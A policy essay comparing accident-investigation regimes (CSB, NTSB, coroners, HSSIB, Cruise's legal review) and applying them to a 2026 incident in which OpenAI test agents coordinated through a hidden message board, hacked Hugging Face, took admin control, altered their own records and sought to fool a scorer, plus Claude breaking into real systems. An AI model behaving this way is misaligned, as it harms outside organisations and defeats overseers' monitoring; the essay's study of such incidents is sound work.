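A company can also do what the board asked and stop a few years later. In *U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board Should Track Adherence* (2007), the EPA's inspector general, who oversees the CSB, found that the board never went back to check for this. The board now surveys a sample of recipients every five years and has published three surveys.

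| | 2010 | 2015 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendations closed in the period | 78 | 201 | 156 |
| Recommendations in the sample | 7 | 17 | 22 |
| Questionnaires returned | 7 of 7 | 8 of 9 | 8 of 9 |
| Recommendations still in effect | 7 of 7 | 16 of 16 | 15 of 18 |

In 2015 the staff checked six of the recommendations themselves, using public sources. The rest of the evidence came from a short form. Valero, for example, ticked yes or no to say whether it was still installing remotely operated shut-off valves in its refineries, and nobody visited the refineries to check.

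The surveys are so small partly because a law meant to reduce paperwork requires a federal agency to get permission from the White House budget office before putting the same questions to ten or more members of the public in a year. The board therefore wrote to nine recipients, which it chose for the importance of the recommendations, not at random. In 2020 Chevron, which had received four of the 22 recommendations in the sample, declined to take part. The board's figure of 83% still in effect leaves out those four. With them included, the board had confirmation that 15 of the 22, or 68%, were still in effect.

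Some of the lapses were harmless. US Ink, for example, was no longer maintaining the fire alarms it had installed in a New Jersey plant because the plant had closed. Several other recipients had improved on what the board asked for. One company in the 2010 survey admitted that its programme had struggled until senior managers revived it, and such candour is a reason to take the answers fairly seriously.

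Still, the board claimed too much when it concluded from the 2015 and 2020 surveys that its recommendations in general remain in effect. Self-reports from nine hand-picked recipients can't support that conclusion. Staff claimed less in the 2010 report. They had spent about 100 hours on that survey and thought they had learned little from it about preventing accidents nationally. They suggested studying refineries before and after the board's major recommendations to the industry. Neither of the later surveys did so, and both reports state that the surveys were not designed to measure impact.

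### Replies to coroners

Published information about coroners' warnings usually ends with the recipient's reply. Georgia Richards, an epidemiologist, created the Preventable Deaths Tracker, which collects these warnings, called prevention of future deaths reports, from England and Wales so that researchers can analyse them together. Richards and colleagues studied reports on deaths involving medicines between 2013 and 2022. Recipients should have sent 1,245 replies, but the researchers could not find 630 of them (51%) on the judiciary's website.

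Some of those recipients may have sent replies that were never put online, so the share that never replied could be lower. The result is poor either way, because recipients have a legal duty to reply, and families and other hospitals can't learn from unpublished replies.

A reply is also weak evidence of action, as Meta's answers after Molly Russell's inquest showed. Georgina Sutherland, Celia Kemp and David Studdert analysed the responses that Victoria requires from organisations. These can show whether an organisation accepted or refused a recommendation and what it promised to do. But they are due within three months, which is often too soon to report a difficult change, and no one has to write again when the work is finished.

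Researchers in New Zealand had fewer written replies to study, because recipients of coroners' recommendations had no general duty to respond. Jennifer Moore's research included interviews with coroners and organisations that had received their recommendations. Interviews can reveal things a formal reply would omit, such as that a recommendation never reached the right person or asked for something the organisation already did. But they rely on people's memories and their willingness to admit that they did nothing.

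These studies can't be used to rank the three systems because they measure different things. One counts published replies, another examines what the replies contain, and the third relies on people's accounts of what happened. The English reply rate of 49% and the CSB closure rate of 88% therefore don't show that the CSB is almost twice as persuasive.

### A regulator that has to follow up

Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, which began work in 2005, investigates accidents independently of the rail companies and the regulator. It normally addresses its recommendations to the regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, even when a company will have to carry them out. The regulator passes each one on, has to make sure the company considers it and acts where appropriate, and reports back to the branch within a year.

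The company doesn't have to obey a recommendation, but it has to explain itself to a body that inspects it regularly and can take enforcement action if the company breaks safety law. This seems a much better position than the CSB's, whose letters Yenkin-Majestic could ignore.

The British arrangement also separates writing recommendations from judging the responses. The American CSB and NTSB do both and publish the success rates, so they are partly assessing their own work. In Britain, the regulator assesses what the company has done, and the branch can publicly record its concerns if it thinks the action was inadequate.

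Every recommendation has to pass through the regulator, so the system is weak if the regulator is timid or too close to the industry. The regulator's own failings may also have contributed to the accident. After a tram overturned in Croydon in 2016, killing seven people, the Rail Accident Investigation Branch recommended that the regulator review its own approach to tram safety. A regulator can't impartially judge its own response to such a recommendation, so an investigator needs some way to raise the matter directly with ministers or Parliament.

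### What seems to help

No controlled comparison has shown how much difference any of these systems makes. Even a fully adopted recommendation may have changed little, because people often start fixing things before a report appears. Uber put a second employee in its test cars almost a year before the NTSB finished its investigation in Tempe. After a light rail vehicle hit the buffer at the end of a line in Norristown, Pennsylvania, in May 2025, the operator worked with NTSB investigators and cut the approach speed at end-of-line stations from 15 to 5 miles an hour before the NTSB had published its report. Adoption rates can therefore include changes that would have happened without the investigator and leave out early changes that it helped bring about.

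A fall in accidents would not prove that the recommendations worked. Investigators tend to arrive after an unusually bad event, so the following years would probably be better even if everyone ignored the report. Researchers would need reliable accident counts, and would have to compare plants that received a recommendation with similar plants that did not. In its 2020 survey report, the CSB noted that its incident database relied on media reports, which were often inaccurate. The reporting rule that began in March 2020 should improve the data on serious releases, but not for earlier years.

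The NTSB's *Status Definitions* (2008) similarly notes that the agency did not formally study the costs and benefits of its recommendations. That is understandable given its full caseload, but it means that the support for several features of these systems comes mostly from common sense and individual cases.

**A named recipient** is the easiest to justify. If a report recommends only that "industry" improve its testing, no company has to respond and no one can tell later whether the recommendation was followed. But the recipient also needs the power to make the change. After the East Palestine derailment, the county's emergency agency revised its plans at the NTSB's request. The revised plan recommends that the agency immediately pass any list of a train's cargo to the officials in charge. The NTSB counted its recommendation as fully implemented, although the agency has no power to make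 the fire services and others follow the plan.

**A duty to reply** should produce more replies, though the English figures show that someone also has to chase them. There is little evidence that the duty leads to action, but it makes a refusal visible and forces the recipient to give a reason that others can check. Applying it to an AI developer would be useful and add little work. The duty would be better if it required a second reply on a fixed date, with evidence that the work was finished.

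When an investigator publishes the status of its recommendations, outsiders can calculate adoption rates themselves. The CSB offers a downloadable spreadsheet of its recommendations, according to its *Recommendation Statuses*, so anyone can separate completed work from refusals. Publication may also shame some recipients into acting, but it did not get OSHA to write a dust standard or Tesla to answer a letter.

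**Persistent follow-up** is supported by the strongest single case. Didion did not at first respond to the nine recommendations the CSB sent it in December 2023. After the board took further steps in 2025, the company began to cooperate that August, and within about a year it had carried out all nine, according to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Closes Didion Milling Recommendations*. The changes included a full dust-control programme. The board also sent letters to Yenkin-Majestic, but that company did nothing that satisfied the board. Two companies are too few to show how often persistence works, but following up costs little compared with an investigation.

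It would also be the easiest of the four to test. A board could send all recipients the usual letter, then choose half of them at random for a visit or a call to their directors, and compare the results two years later. An AI investigator would have too few developers to test this well on its own, but it could pool its results with those of older boards.

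## Keeping safety findings apart from blame

Investigators can't recommend anything until people tell them what went wrong, and many people have good reasons not to. A nurse who admits giving the wrong dose could lose her job, and what an engineer tells investigators could help someone sue her employer.

People can be afraid to speak even when nobody is suing. Nearly two-fifths of NHS staff say they do not feel safe to speak up about concerns, according to Patient Safety Learning's *The King's Speech 2026* (2026). The law can make speaking up less risky by keeping an investigator's conclusions out of court, by forbidding the investigator to decide who is liable, or by keeping witnesses' statements secret.

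### What American courts may hear

Under the U.S. Code, nobody may use any part of an NTSB accident report in a civil action for damages over a matter the report mentions. The Code of Federal Regulations (2006) explains that Congress wanted to keep the agency out of such suits, and that the agency should not have undue influence over them. A jury might well treat a federal agency's finding of probable cause as settling the case.

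The ban covers the NTSB's final report but not the factual reports its investigators write beforehand. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) states that no statute bars the factual reports from court and that the NTSB does not object to their use. If a factual report includes a bearing temperature that a railway's mechanic signed for, a claimant can use that reading against the railway.

NTSB staff can testify about the facts and cite their own factual reports, but they may not use the agency's final report for any purpose while testifying, according to CustomsMobile's *Use of reports*. They also may not give expert opinions, which might reveal the agency's views.

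Lawyers who rely on the wrong document can have their evidence excluded. Mondaq's *Federal Court Strikes NTSB Report And Expert Opinion That Relied On It* describes a suit between Olympic Air and a helicopter parts company. The court struck out an NTSB report and the parts of an expert's statement that relied on it, despite the argument that facts from an NTSB investigation are admissible.

The Chemical Safety Board's findings have similar protection. Its staff may not give expert opinions in damages suits either, because the board relies heavily on its investigators' opinions when it deliberates, according to the regulation reproduced by FindLaw. So the families of the workers killed at Longview couldn't quote the board's view of why the tank failed. They could still demand that the company hand over the inspection contractor's warnings, and they could hire their own metallurgist.

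These rules protect the investigating body more than its witnesses. The NTSB routinely publishes interview transcripts with its factual reports, so an engineer's employer and the claimants can read what she told investigators.

### What an inquest leaves open

A coroner's conclusion must not appear to decide liability, so Andrew Walker, the coroner at Molly Russell's inquest, could find that online content had contributed to her death, but not that Meta had been negligent.

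The rule does little to make witnesses more candid. They give evidence in public and usually under oath, and a family that later sues can use what it heard. Witnesses may refuse to answer a question if the answer might incriminate them, and the coroner must tell them so. This helps witnesses who fear prosecution, but not those who fear being sued or sacked. Some witnesses are candid anyway, as Pinterest's Judson Hoffman was at Molly's inquest.

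### England's safe space

The strongest protection covers investigations by the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which looks into patient safety incidents in England. It took its present form in October 2023 under the *Health and Care Act 2022*. The Act bars it from assessing blame or liability, and from deciding whether a regulator should act against anyone.

HSSIB can order people to answer questions and hand over documents or equipment. Anyone who refuses without a reasonable excuse, or knowingly gives false information, commits an offence and can be fined. But people can withhold anything that might incriminate them or is legally privileged.

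In return, HSSIB must keep secret almost all the non-public material it holds for an investigation. This protection, called the "safe space", covers documents and equipment as well as interviews. Staff who knowingly leak the material commit an offence. HSSIB's reports may not name a witness, or anyone involved in the incident, without that person's consent.

The reports are also inadmissible in more kinds of proceedings than the American ones. The Act keeps them out of civil and criminal cases, employment tribunals and proceedings before professional regulators, so a nurse need not worry that her regulator will use the report to strike her off. The High Court can make an exception only if the interests of justice outweigh the harm to patient safety and to investigations, including the risk of deterring future witnesses.

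Anyone can ask the High Court to order the release of protected material, according to HSIB, HSSIB's predecessor. HSSIB's *Sharing information* says HSSIB can also disclose material without a court order if it reasonably believes this is necessary to address a serious and continuing safety risk. It can include protected material in a report if the benefit to patients outweighs the likely harm.

The government originally planned to let coroners see the material too. MDU Journal's *Safe spaces and the Health Services Safety Investigations Body* describes how the MDU, which defends doctors in legal and disciplinary cases, campaigned against this. The MDU argued that doctors would not engage fully if they feared blame. In *Health and Care Bill, Lords Amendments, 30th March 2022*, Philippa Whitford (2022) thanked ministers for accepting an amendment that strengthened the safe space. Coroners now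 have to apply to the High Court for access, like everyone else.

### Families and the ombudsman object

These rules protect hospital staff but may disadvantage patients. The law firm Hodge Jones & Allen represented a patient who had used data protection law to request documents from HSSIB's predecessor. In the firm's *The Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB)*, her solicitor complained that the Act cast a "cloak of secrecy" over the investigators' work and that the ban on disclosure applied even to the patient.

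The Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO), which investigates complaints about the NHS, had a different objection. It pointed out in its *Health and Care Bill* (2022) that it would need the High Court's permission to see material in the safe space, the first such restriction in its 55 years. It wanted access for all its health investigations, including those into complaints about HSSIB.

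The usual reply to families is that the safe space doesn't cover the hospital's own records. They can still ask the hospital for medical notes and sue it, and its internal investigations have no comparable protection. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Contrasting the duty of candour and the safe space* describes a case in which claimants won access to material from an investigation by Sheffield Teaching Hospitals. HSSIB must also publish how it will involve patients and families in its investigations. It must send a draft report to anyone the report could adversely affect, and explain why if it doesn't take their comments into account.

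This is a reasonable answer to most of the families' complaint, but if a doctor told only HSSIB about a mistake and never wrote it down, the family might never learn of it. The reply also doesn't address the ombudsman's point about complaints against HSSIB. No public body should be able to withhold evidence about its own conduct, and a narrow exception for those complaints would probably frighten few doctors.

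### The plan to move HSSIB into a regulator

A regulator nearly took over the safe space in 2026. The government's Health Bill would have abolished HSSIB and given its work to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can take enforcement action against them. TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 59* (2026) records the July debate in a Commons committee.

The minister, Karin Smyth, argued that patients and staff faced a confusing array of more than 70 organisations and feedback channels, and that HSSIB was too isolated to have much effect. Investigators would form a separate unit within the regulator, with limits on what they could share with its inspectors.

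Her Conservative opponent, Caroline Johnson, doubted that staff would trust a safe space inside the body that regulates their hospital. She also asked what would happen if the regulator's own failings had contributed to an incident. HSSIB's chief executive had told the committee that commenting on the regulator from inside it would be "very difficult".

The regulator, too, warned that it could end up arguing against itself in the High Court, according to HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court*. This would presumably happen if its inspectors wanted material that its investigators had to keep secret.

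The government dropped the plan in October 2026 (Patient Safety Learning, *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions*, 2026) and changed the bill to preserve HSSIB's current legal status (Department of Health and Social Care, *Health Bill*, 2026). This was the right decision because, although Smyth's internal restrictions might have worked on paper, they also needed the trust of frightened nurses.

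### Cruise investigates itself through its lawyers

A company can also commission an investigation through its own lawyers, which gives it far more control over what comes out.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, but its software had mistaken the collision for a side impact, so it tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars, accusing the company of failing to disclose the dragging.

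The next day Cruise and two General Motors holding companies hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told officials and the media, not whether the cars were safe. An engineering firm, Exponent, examined the crash itself and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but that an attentive one would not have driven on without checking. Cruise published Exponent's report with confidential business information removed, apparently including much of the analysis of how the software responded to the collision.

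Quinn Emanuel's access was much better than METR's at OpenAI. Cruise gave the lawyers access to all its documents and staff, and they reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. The lawyers had to decide whether Cruise had misled regulators, but they didn't interview any regulators. In December, while the review was under way, Cruise announced it was cutting 24% of its staff. Some contractors who had been at the scene then declined to talk to the lawyers.

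The report Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission follows events almost hour by hour. An engineer told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 on the morning after the crash, and more than 100 employees knew before that day's meetings with officials. Notes from one preparatory meeting called the dragging "the biggest issue".

But the Cruise employees who met officials did not bring up the dragging. They planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident and wait for questions. In three meetings, with the mayor's office, the state motor vehicle department and the federal road safety regulator (NHTSA), a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing the video clearly, and nobody asked about the dragging. That afternoon the employees played the video without trouble to the city's transport, police and fire officials, who noticed the movement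 at once and asked about it.

Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with news stories that wrongly blamed their taxi for the first collision. Journalists saw only a shorter video that stopped before the taxi hit the woman. Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports it sent to NHTSA one day and ten days after the crash. Its leaders had made a paralegal mainly responsible for preparing those reports.

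Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. It noted that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video the day after the crash, which suggests the company was not trying to hide the dragging. But it also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the motor vehicle department didn't notice the dragging.

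### What the authorities did next

When the report came out in January 2024, GM said it was cooperating with investigations by the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to Fortune (2024). NHTSA later required Cruise to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty. By then, Cruise had found and amended four crash reports that needed more detail. Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash* reported that the utilities commission reached a separate settlement.

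In November 2024 Cruise admitted giving NHTSA a false record, intending to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine and report annually to prosecutors, who could revive the charge if it broke the three-year agreement. In *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, the U.S. Attorney's Office gave Cruise credit for conducting a thorough internal investigation and publishing the findings. The credit for publishing was generous, because a judge at the utilities commission had already ordered Cruise to file the report there.

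The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's conclusion about intent. The two differ partly in scope, because the criminal charge concerned a written report and the law firm was judging Cruise's conduct as a whole. Cruise may also have accepted the charge to avoid a trial. But the law firm took a kinder view of its client's motives than the client later accepted in a criminal case. The chronology in Quinn Emanuel's report therefore deserves more trust than its conclusion about intent.

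Even so, the report is unusually frank for one that a company commissioned. Dan Luu, who published a summary of it, argued that much of the conduct it condemns is normal in technology companies, and that most large ones are probably less open. If so, an AI developer's staff could easily mislead a regulator in the same way without planning to.

### Who owns the secret

Every page of Quinn Emanuel's report is marked as protected by attorney-client privilege. In American law, this privilege lets a client keep confidential communications with its lawyers secret if the purpose was to get legal advice. The related work-product doctrine gives some protection to material that lawyers and their helpers prepare because they expect litigation.

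In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court applied attorney-client privilege to what employees tell their company's lawyers during an internal investigation. The privilege does not protect the underlying facts, so a claimant's lawyer can ask an engineer under oath what she saw, but not what she told the company's lawyer about it.

The privilege belongs to the company, which can give it up whenever that looks useful. Cruise shared certain privileged documents with prosecutors, who counted this in its favour. An employee who confides in the company's lawyers cannot stop the company from passing her words to the government to get better terms for itself. HSSIB's safe space protects a witness's statement even if her employer wants it published.

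Companies can't make a technical report privileged just by hiring the experts through a law firm. After Capital One's 2019 data breach, the bank's lawyers hired the security firm Mandiant to investigate, but a federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report because the bank would have commissioned much the same work for business reasons. OpenAI might face a similar argument over the work CrowdStrike did for it after the Hugging Face breach.

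### Lawsuits beside a safety inquiry in 2026

Any safety inquiry into that breach now has to run alongside California's suit against OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, is also investigating. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Staff who could help a safety investigator may have to answer similar questions under oath, and their employers' lawyers will want the answers to match.

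METR is a private organisation, so neither of the American bans on using reports in court applies to its work. California could try to obtain METR's notes from its interviews with OpenAI's researchers. The researchers METR interviews next may know this and say less.

Giving a new federal investigator the NTSB's legal protection would only partly solve the problem. The NTSB's rule applies to civil actions for damages, but California wants court orders, penalties and OpenAI's profits, so a court could decide that the rule doesn't apply to such a case. The English law avoids this argument by listing the proceedings it covers, including those before regulators. Congress would have to decide whether to go that far.

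### How far protection should go

The case for protecting witnesses is strongest for near misses. Danny Chambers, a Liberal Democrat MP, told the July committee that people must feel able to report them so that services can improve before anyone is hurt. An AI developer's staff will often be the only people who know that an agent nearly escaped, and they are unlikely to tell an outsider if doing so leads to a deposition.

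There is also a serious argument that protection shields wrongdoing. It can deny injured people the clearest account of what happened to them, and a company might give an investigator damaging documents in the hope of keeping them from everyone else. Fear of liability can obstruct learning, but it also gives companies a reason to be careful, as liability is meant to do. There is also little evidence that protection makes people more candid. The NHS survey shows that many staff are afraid to speak, but it doesn't show that a safe space would reduce that fear.

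A sensible compromise would protect individuals' statements to the investigator and the investigator's conclusions, but leave the company's own records open to courts and regulators. An engineer would then have less to fear from describing a warning she ignored, while her employer would still have to hand over the warning. The messages Cruise's staff sent each other on the night of the crash were among the best evidence in the case, and a safety inquiry should not keep such messages from prosecutors.

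The same should apply to AI transcripts. An agent won't speak less freely because a judge might read its logs. But its developer might keep fewer logs, so the law would also have to require developers to preserve them.

Protection for individuals should not cover lies to the investigator or stop the investigator from warning people about a continuing danger. If an engineer revealed that a model still in use had the same fault as the one that escaped, the investigator would have to be free to tell the model's users that day.

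## The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents

Eight days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, three METR researchers were in its offices reading the agents' transcripts. OpenAI had invited them and set the terms of their visit.

### What happened in July

On 7 July 2026, OpenAI restarted a set of tests with ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks that measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent had to exploit a specified flaw in a target program and bring back a hidden piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents found they could leave messages for one another in Artifactory, the package software they all used. According to METR, about 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on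 Hugging Face that peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI says the agents ran commands on Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four of its private code repositories. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and said so publicly the next day.

### Seven questions about the agents

OpenAI and the investigators reached an agreement on 29 July, and work began that evening. METR sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, joined them. They planned to spend two days on site and answer seven questions:

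- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they take steps to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the design of ExploitGym contribute?

The day before the agreement, METR published a description of what such an investigation could cover, and the first six questions closely resemble questions in it. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The answer was yes, because ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and an impossible task pushes an agent to look for a cheat. This finding is useful, but it also suits OpenAI, since a company would rather discuss flaws in a test than its own decision to run it.

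The agreement leaves out three subjects in METR's description: whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training produced the behaviour and what could correct it. The agreement also ruled out questions about how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were any good. Another developer hoping to avoid a similar incident would need to know most of these things.

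The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI told METR that it chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory that day, and the second because it was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Those dates are sensible if Hugging Face is the whole subject, but they meant METR could not investigate the improvised message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' takeover of administrator control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure on 19 July. Even within the agreed period, nearly all the transcripts METR read dated from 7 July or later.

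The questions also did not cover OpenAI's staff, even within the agreed dates. OpenAI's own report suggests there was much to ask them about. On 27 June its responders traced the suspicious activity to agents that were using Artifactory as a message board, but advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why it mattered.

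After the East Palestine derailment, the NTSB found that a crucial opinion had never reached the official who had to decide. Something similar seems to have happened at OpenAI, but the only outside investigators there had no mandate to find out why.

### From 80 transcripts to 1,300

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the team about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. When the team asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and then, late on the last day, a full set of 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments of files, and the team eventually worked out that the entries made up over 70,000 separate messages and files.

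The team sent OpenAI a first report on 1 August, saying they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how complete the data was. Two days later they proposed a broader set of records that would resolve this uncertainty. They offered to continue without those records as long as the report described the gap, and OpenAI accepted because assembling them would have taken substantial extra time.

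On the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the team learned that OpenAI's staff had chosen the transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. The team then tested the collection by picking 100 messages at random from the board. Fifteen were about the attack, but the team could find the agents behind only three of them. OpenAI repeated the test with around 300 messages about the attack and traced a quarter of them. It estimated that, overall, the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

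OpenAI invited the team back for 15 and 16 August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, which partly overlapped with the earlier ones. This time OpenAI had selected them with a simple search for any agent that had accessed the main message board during the incident. The team sampled another 100 messages from the board and traced all but one to an agent in the collection. Some transcripts still had gaps, so METR estimated that it now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

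The new material changed the findings considerably. The team could now see which agents had written and read each message, and so work out how the attack had grown out of earlier joint projects. They learned that PHASEONE, a word that appeared in many messages, was the name of an agent that organised much of the work, not a stage in one of these projects as they had thought. They also discovered only on this third visit that some agents had altered parts of their own records. If the investigation had ended after two days as planned, it would have rested on less than a third of the evidence and would probably have missed all of this.

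OpenAI deserves credit for letting the team return, which it had no duty to do, and for repeating a test that showed its own data to be inadequate. Nothing suggests that it chose the first transcripts to mislead anyone. But a search for signs of intrusion will mostly find the intruders and miss much of what led up to the attack. Nearly 300 transcripts might have seemed enough to an investigator who hadn't thought to test them.

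Even at the end, the team had to rely on OpenAI's assurance that it had not edited the transcripts, though they saw no sign of editing. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day after agents had gained control of the machines that held it. METR thinks it unlikely that agents had deleted or changed messages by then, but couldn't rule it out. An investigator with a legal right to preserve evidence would still face this problem if the developer took a week to notice the incident.

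OpenAI also didn't give the team access to the prototype, which accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack, and said its own researchers had no access either. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant that no one on the team could give the model the same task with one detail changed and see whether it still misbehaved. Reading transcripts can't replace that kind of experiment, which is probably the closest AI equivalent to testing a failed valve.

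### Using OpenAI's model to read the transcripts

GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that did much of the reading, also powered the other 5% or so of the agents in the attack. METR lists this among the investigation's main weaknesses. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the team could only spot-check. One copy left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

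GPT-5.6 Sol also described the agents' behaviour too favourably. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the team had a second copy of the model review the case, its response suggested that the first copy might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, given that other agents had approved the submission. METR saw no evidence that the model lied in its analysis, but was not confident that METR would have noticed if it had.

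The team could not have read so much in six days without AI, and OpenAI helped by raising the amount of text they could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Still, having another developer's model read a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI objected to sending its prototype's reasoning to a competitor, it could run a freely downloadable model on its own computers.

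The free credits seem less of a problem. METR had to spend the $400,000 worth on investigating OpenAI, so they were not much of an inducement. But they probably covered the largest single cost of the work, and OpenAI could have stopped providing them at any point.

### What OpenAI could change in the text

OpenAI redacted non-public material from the published report and removed some details of how it had trained and used the prototype. It also limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. The team's private report to OpenAI had contained more than 100. For publication, the team paraphrased others and marked where it was unsure what an agent had meant.

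The company saw several drafts between 1 and 24 August. It sent comments as well as redactions, and METR says the team made corrections and edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. Checking a draft for factual errors is normal, and the Chemical Safety Board sometimes lets companies do it. But comments on emphasis and tone can make a finding sound milder without removing any facts.

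METR could have published OpenAI's comments, with any secrets removed, as the NTSB does with the parties' submissions. METR admitted that worry about deterring future invitations affected its drafting and editing, but readers don't know which passages it affected.

### Where OpenAI's report differs

OpenAI published its own report on the same day, 26 August. It had read METR's drafts, but METR had not seen OpenAI's report and had no mandate to check it. The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding or stealing solutions. METR found that the agents already knew how to produce the answers and were mainly worried that the automated scorer would disqualify them for getting the answers the wrong way. They hoped to find out how the scorer worked so they could fool it.

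METR had GPT-5.6 Sol examine 100 agents that joined the attack in the busiest hour. It classified 97 of them as interested in the scorer. It judged this interest to be the main motive of about 60 agents, and finding solutions or other agents' records to be the main motive of about 30. The team did not have time to review these classifications carefully, so the exact numbers may be wrong. OpenAI's test setup did not include the check that the agents were worried about.

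The difference affects what a developer should do next, because hiding the answers better would not stop agents that already have them. The difference is also the best evidence that METR could reach its own conclusions, since OpenAI had the drafts for weeks and METR still published a different explanation.

The reports also seem to conflict on the altered records. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. METR found altered entries in at least 96 of the transcripts OpenAI had given it, although all looked like small-scale tests. Both statements could be true if OpenAI's monitors use different logs, or if OpenAI was describing only training. METR could have asked about this if it had seen OpenAI's report before publication.

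OpenAI reported on some subjects it had put off limits to METR. It said that, during one training run for the prototype, the model had increasingly learned to probe and exploit its surroundings. In one training task, an agent broke into the place where OpenAI kept a reference program, copied the program into its answer, and earned a reward. This is probably the most important finding in either report, since it helps explain why the agents behaved as they did. The finding is more believable because it reflects badly on OpenAI, but no outsider has confirmed it.

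Other claims need more caution because they favour OpenAI. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says the instructions and controls in its products made such behaviour over 100 times less likely in one test. METR thought OpenAI's usual cybersecurity filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but testing this was out of scope.

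Readers can't give much weight to CrowdStrike's validation, because the firm was assisting OpenAI's lawyers and OpenAI does not say which findings the firm validated or what it concluded.

OpenAI did not respond to Forlini's request for comment about the missing prompt. She also found other omissions. At the Black Hat security conference three weeks earlier, OpenAI's staff had shown examples of the messages their agents left for one another, but the report gives little more than a short request from May for a missing file and a hypothetical message. METR's account is better on both points. It quotes many of the messages and summarises the prompt's instructions, which told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail.

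### No recommendations

METR's report contains its main findings, an account of how the team worked, and answers to the seven questions. It has no recommendations because the agreement excluded remedies, so METR did only the first half of a safety investigator's job. A coroner or the NTSB would also have named who should act, and outsiders could later have checked whether they did.

METR had more freedom in its other work. Its president's testimony, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), discussed patterns across the industry and how to anticipate future incidents. In October METR argued that developers should treat the tools that record what AI systems do as critical to security, which is good advice, but no developer is required to respond to it.

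The only plan for preventing a repeat is OpenAI's own. It covers security, monitoring, model training and incident handling, and parts of it are specific. For example, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. An outsider could easily check whether they do, but no outsider has that job. OpenAI says its internal safety advisers and a board committee have reviewed the work.

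### Whether it was independent

Critics thought calling this investigation independent was misleading because OpenAI had so much control over it and could decline to invite METR next time. In their view, the company got the good publicity of an independent investigation without undergoing one. Some also thought three people were far too few for an incident of this size.

METR thinks the investigation "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. OpenAI gave METR access while its own inquiry was still under way, showed the team the agents' unedited reasoning, and kept answering requests for more information. No outside investigator had compelled it to do this. Without METR, the public would have had only OpenAI's account of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and that account now looks incomplete at best.

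The critics are right to object to the word "independent". METR's conclusions seem to be its own, but an independent investigator also needs to choose the questions, and OpenAI had the final say on those. "Outside investigation" would have been a more accurate title. METR is right that the work was worth doing, but a voluntary precedent doesn't bind anyone. The next developer could offer two days and 80 transcripts, and METR could only accept or decline.

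### Anthropic's reviews of its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. On 30 July Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Claude, its AI model, had broken into the systems of real organisations. All three happened during hacking exercises involving Irregular, a company that runs tests for Anthropic. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access.

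Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, blamed a failure of operational security and two faults in the models, rather than that mistake alone. The models had reasoned their way to convenient conclusions and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task.
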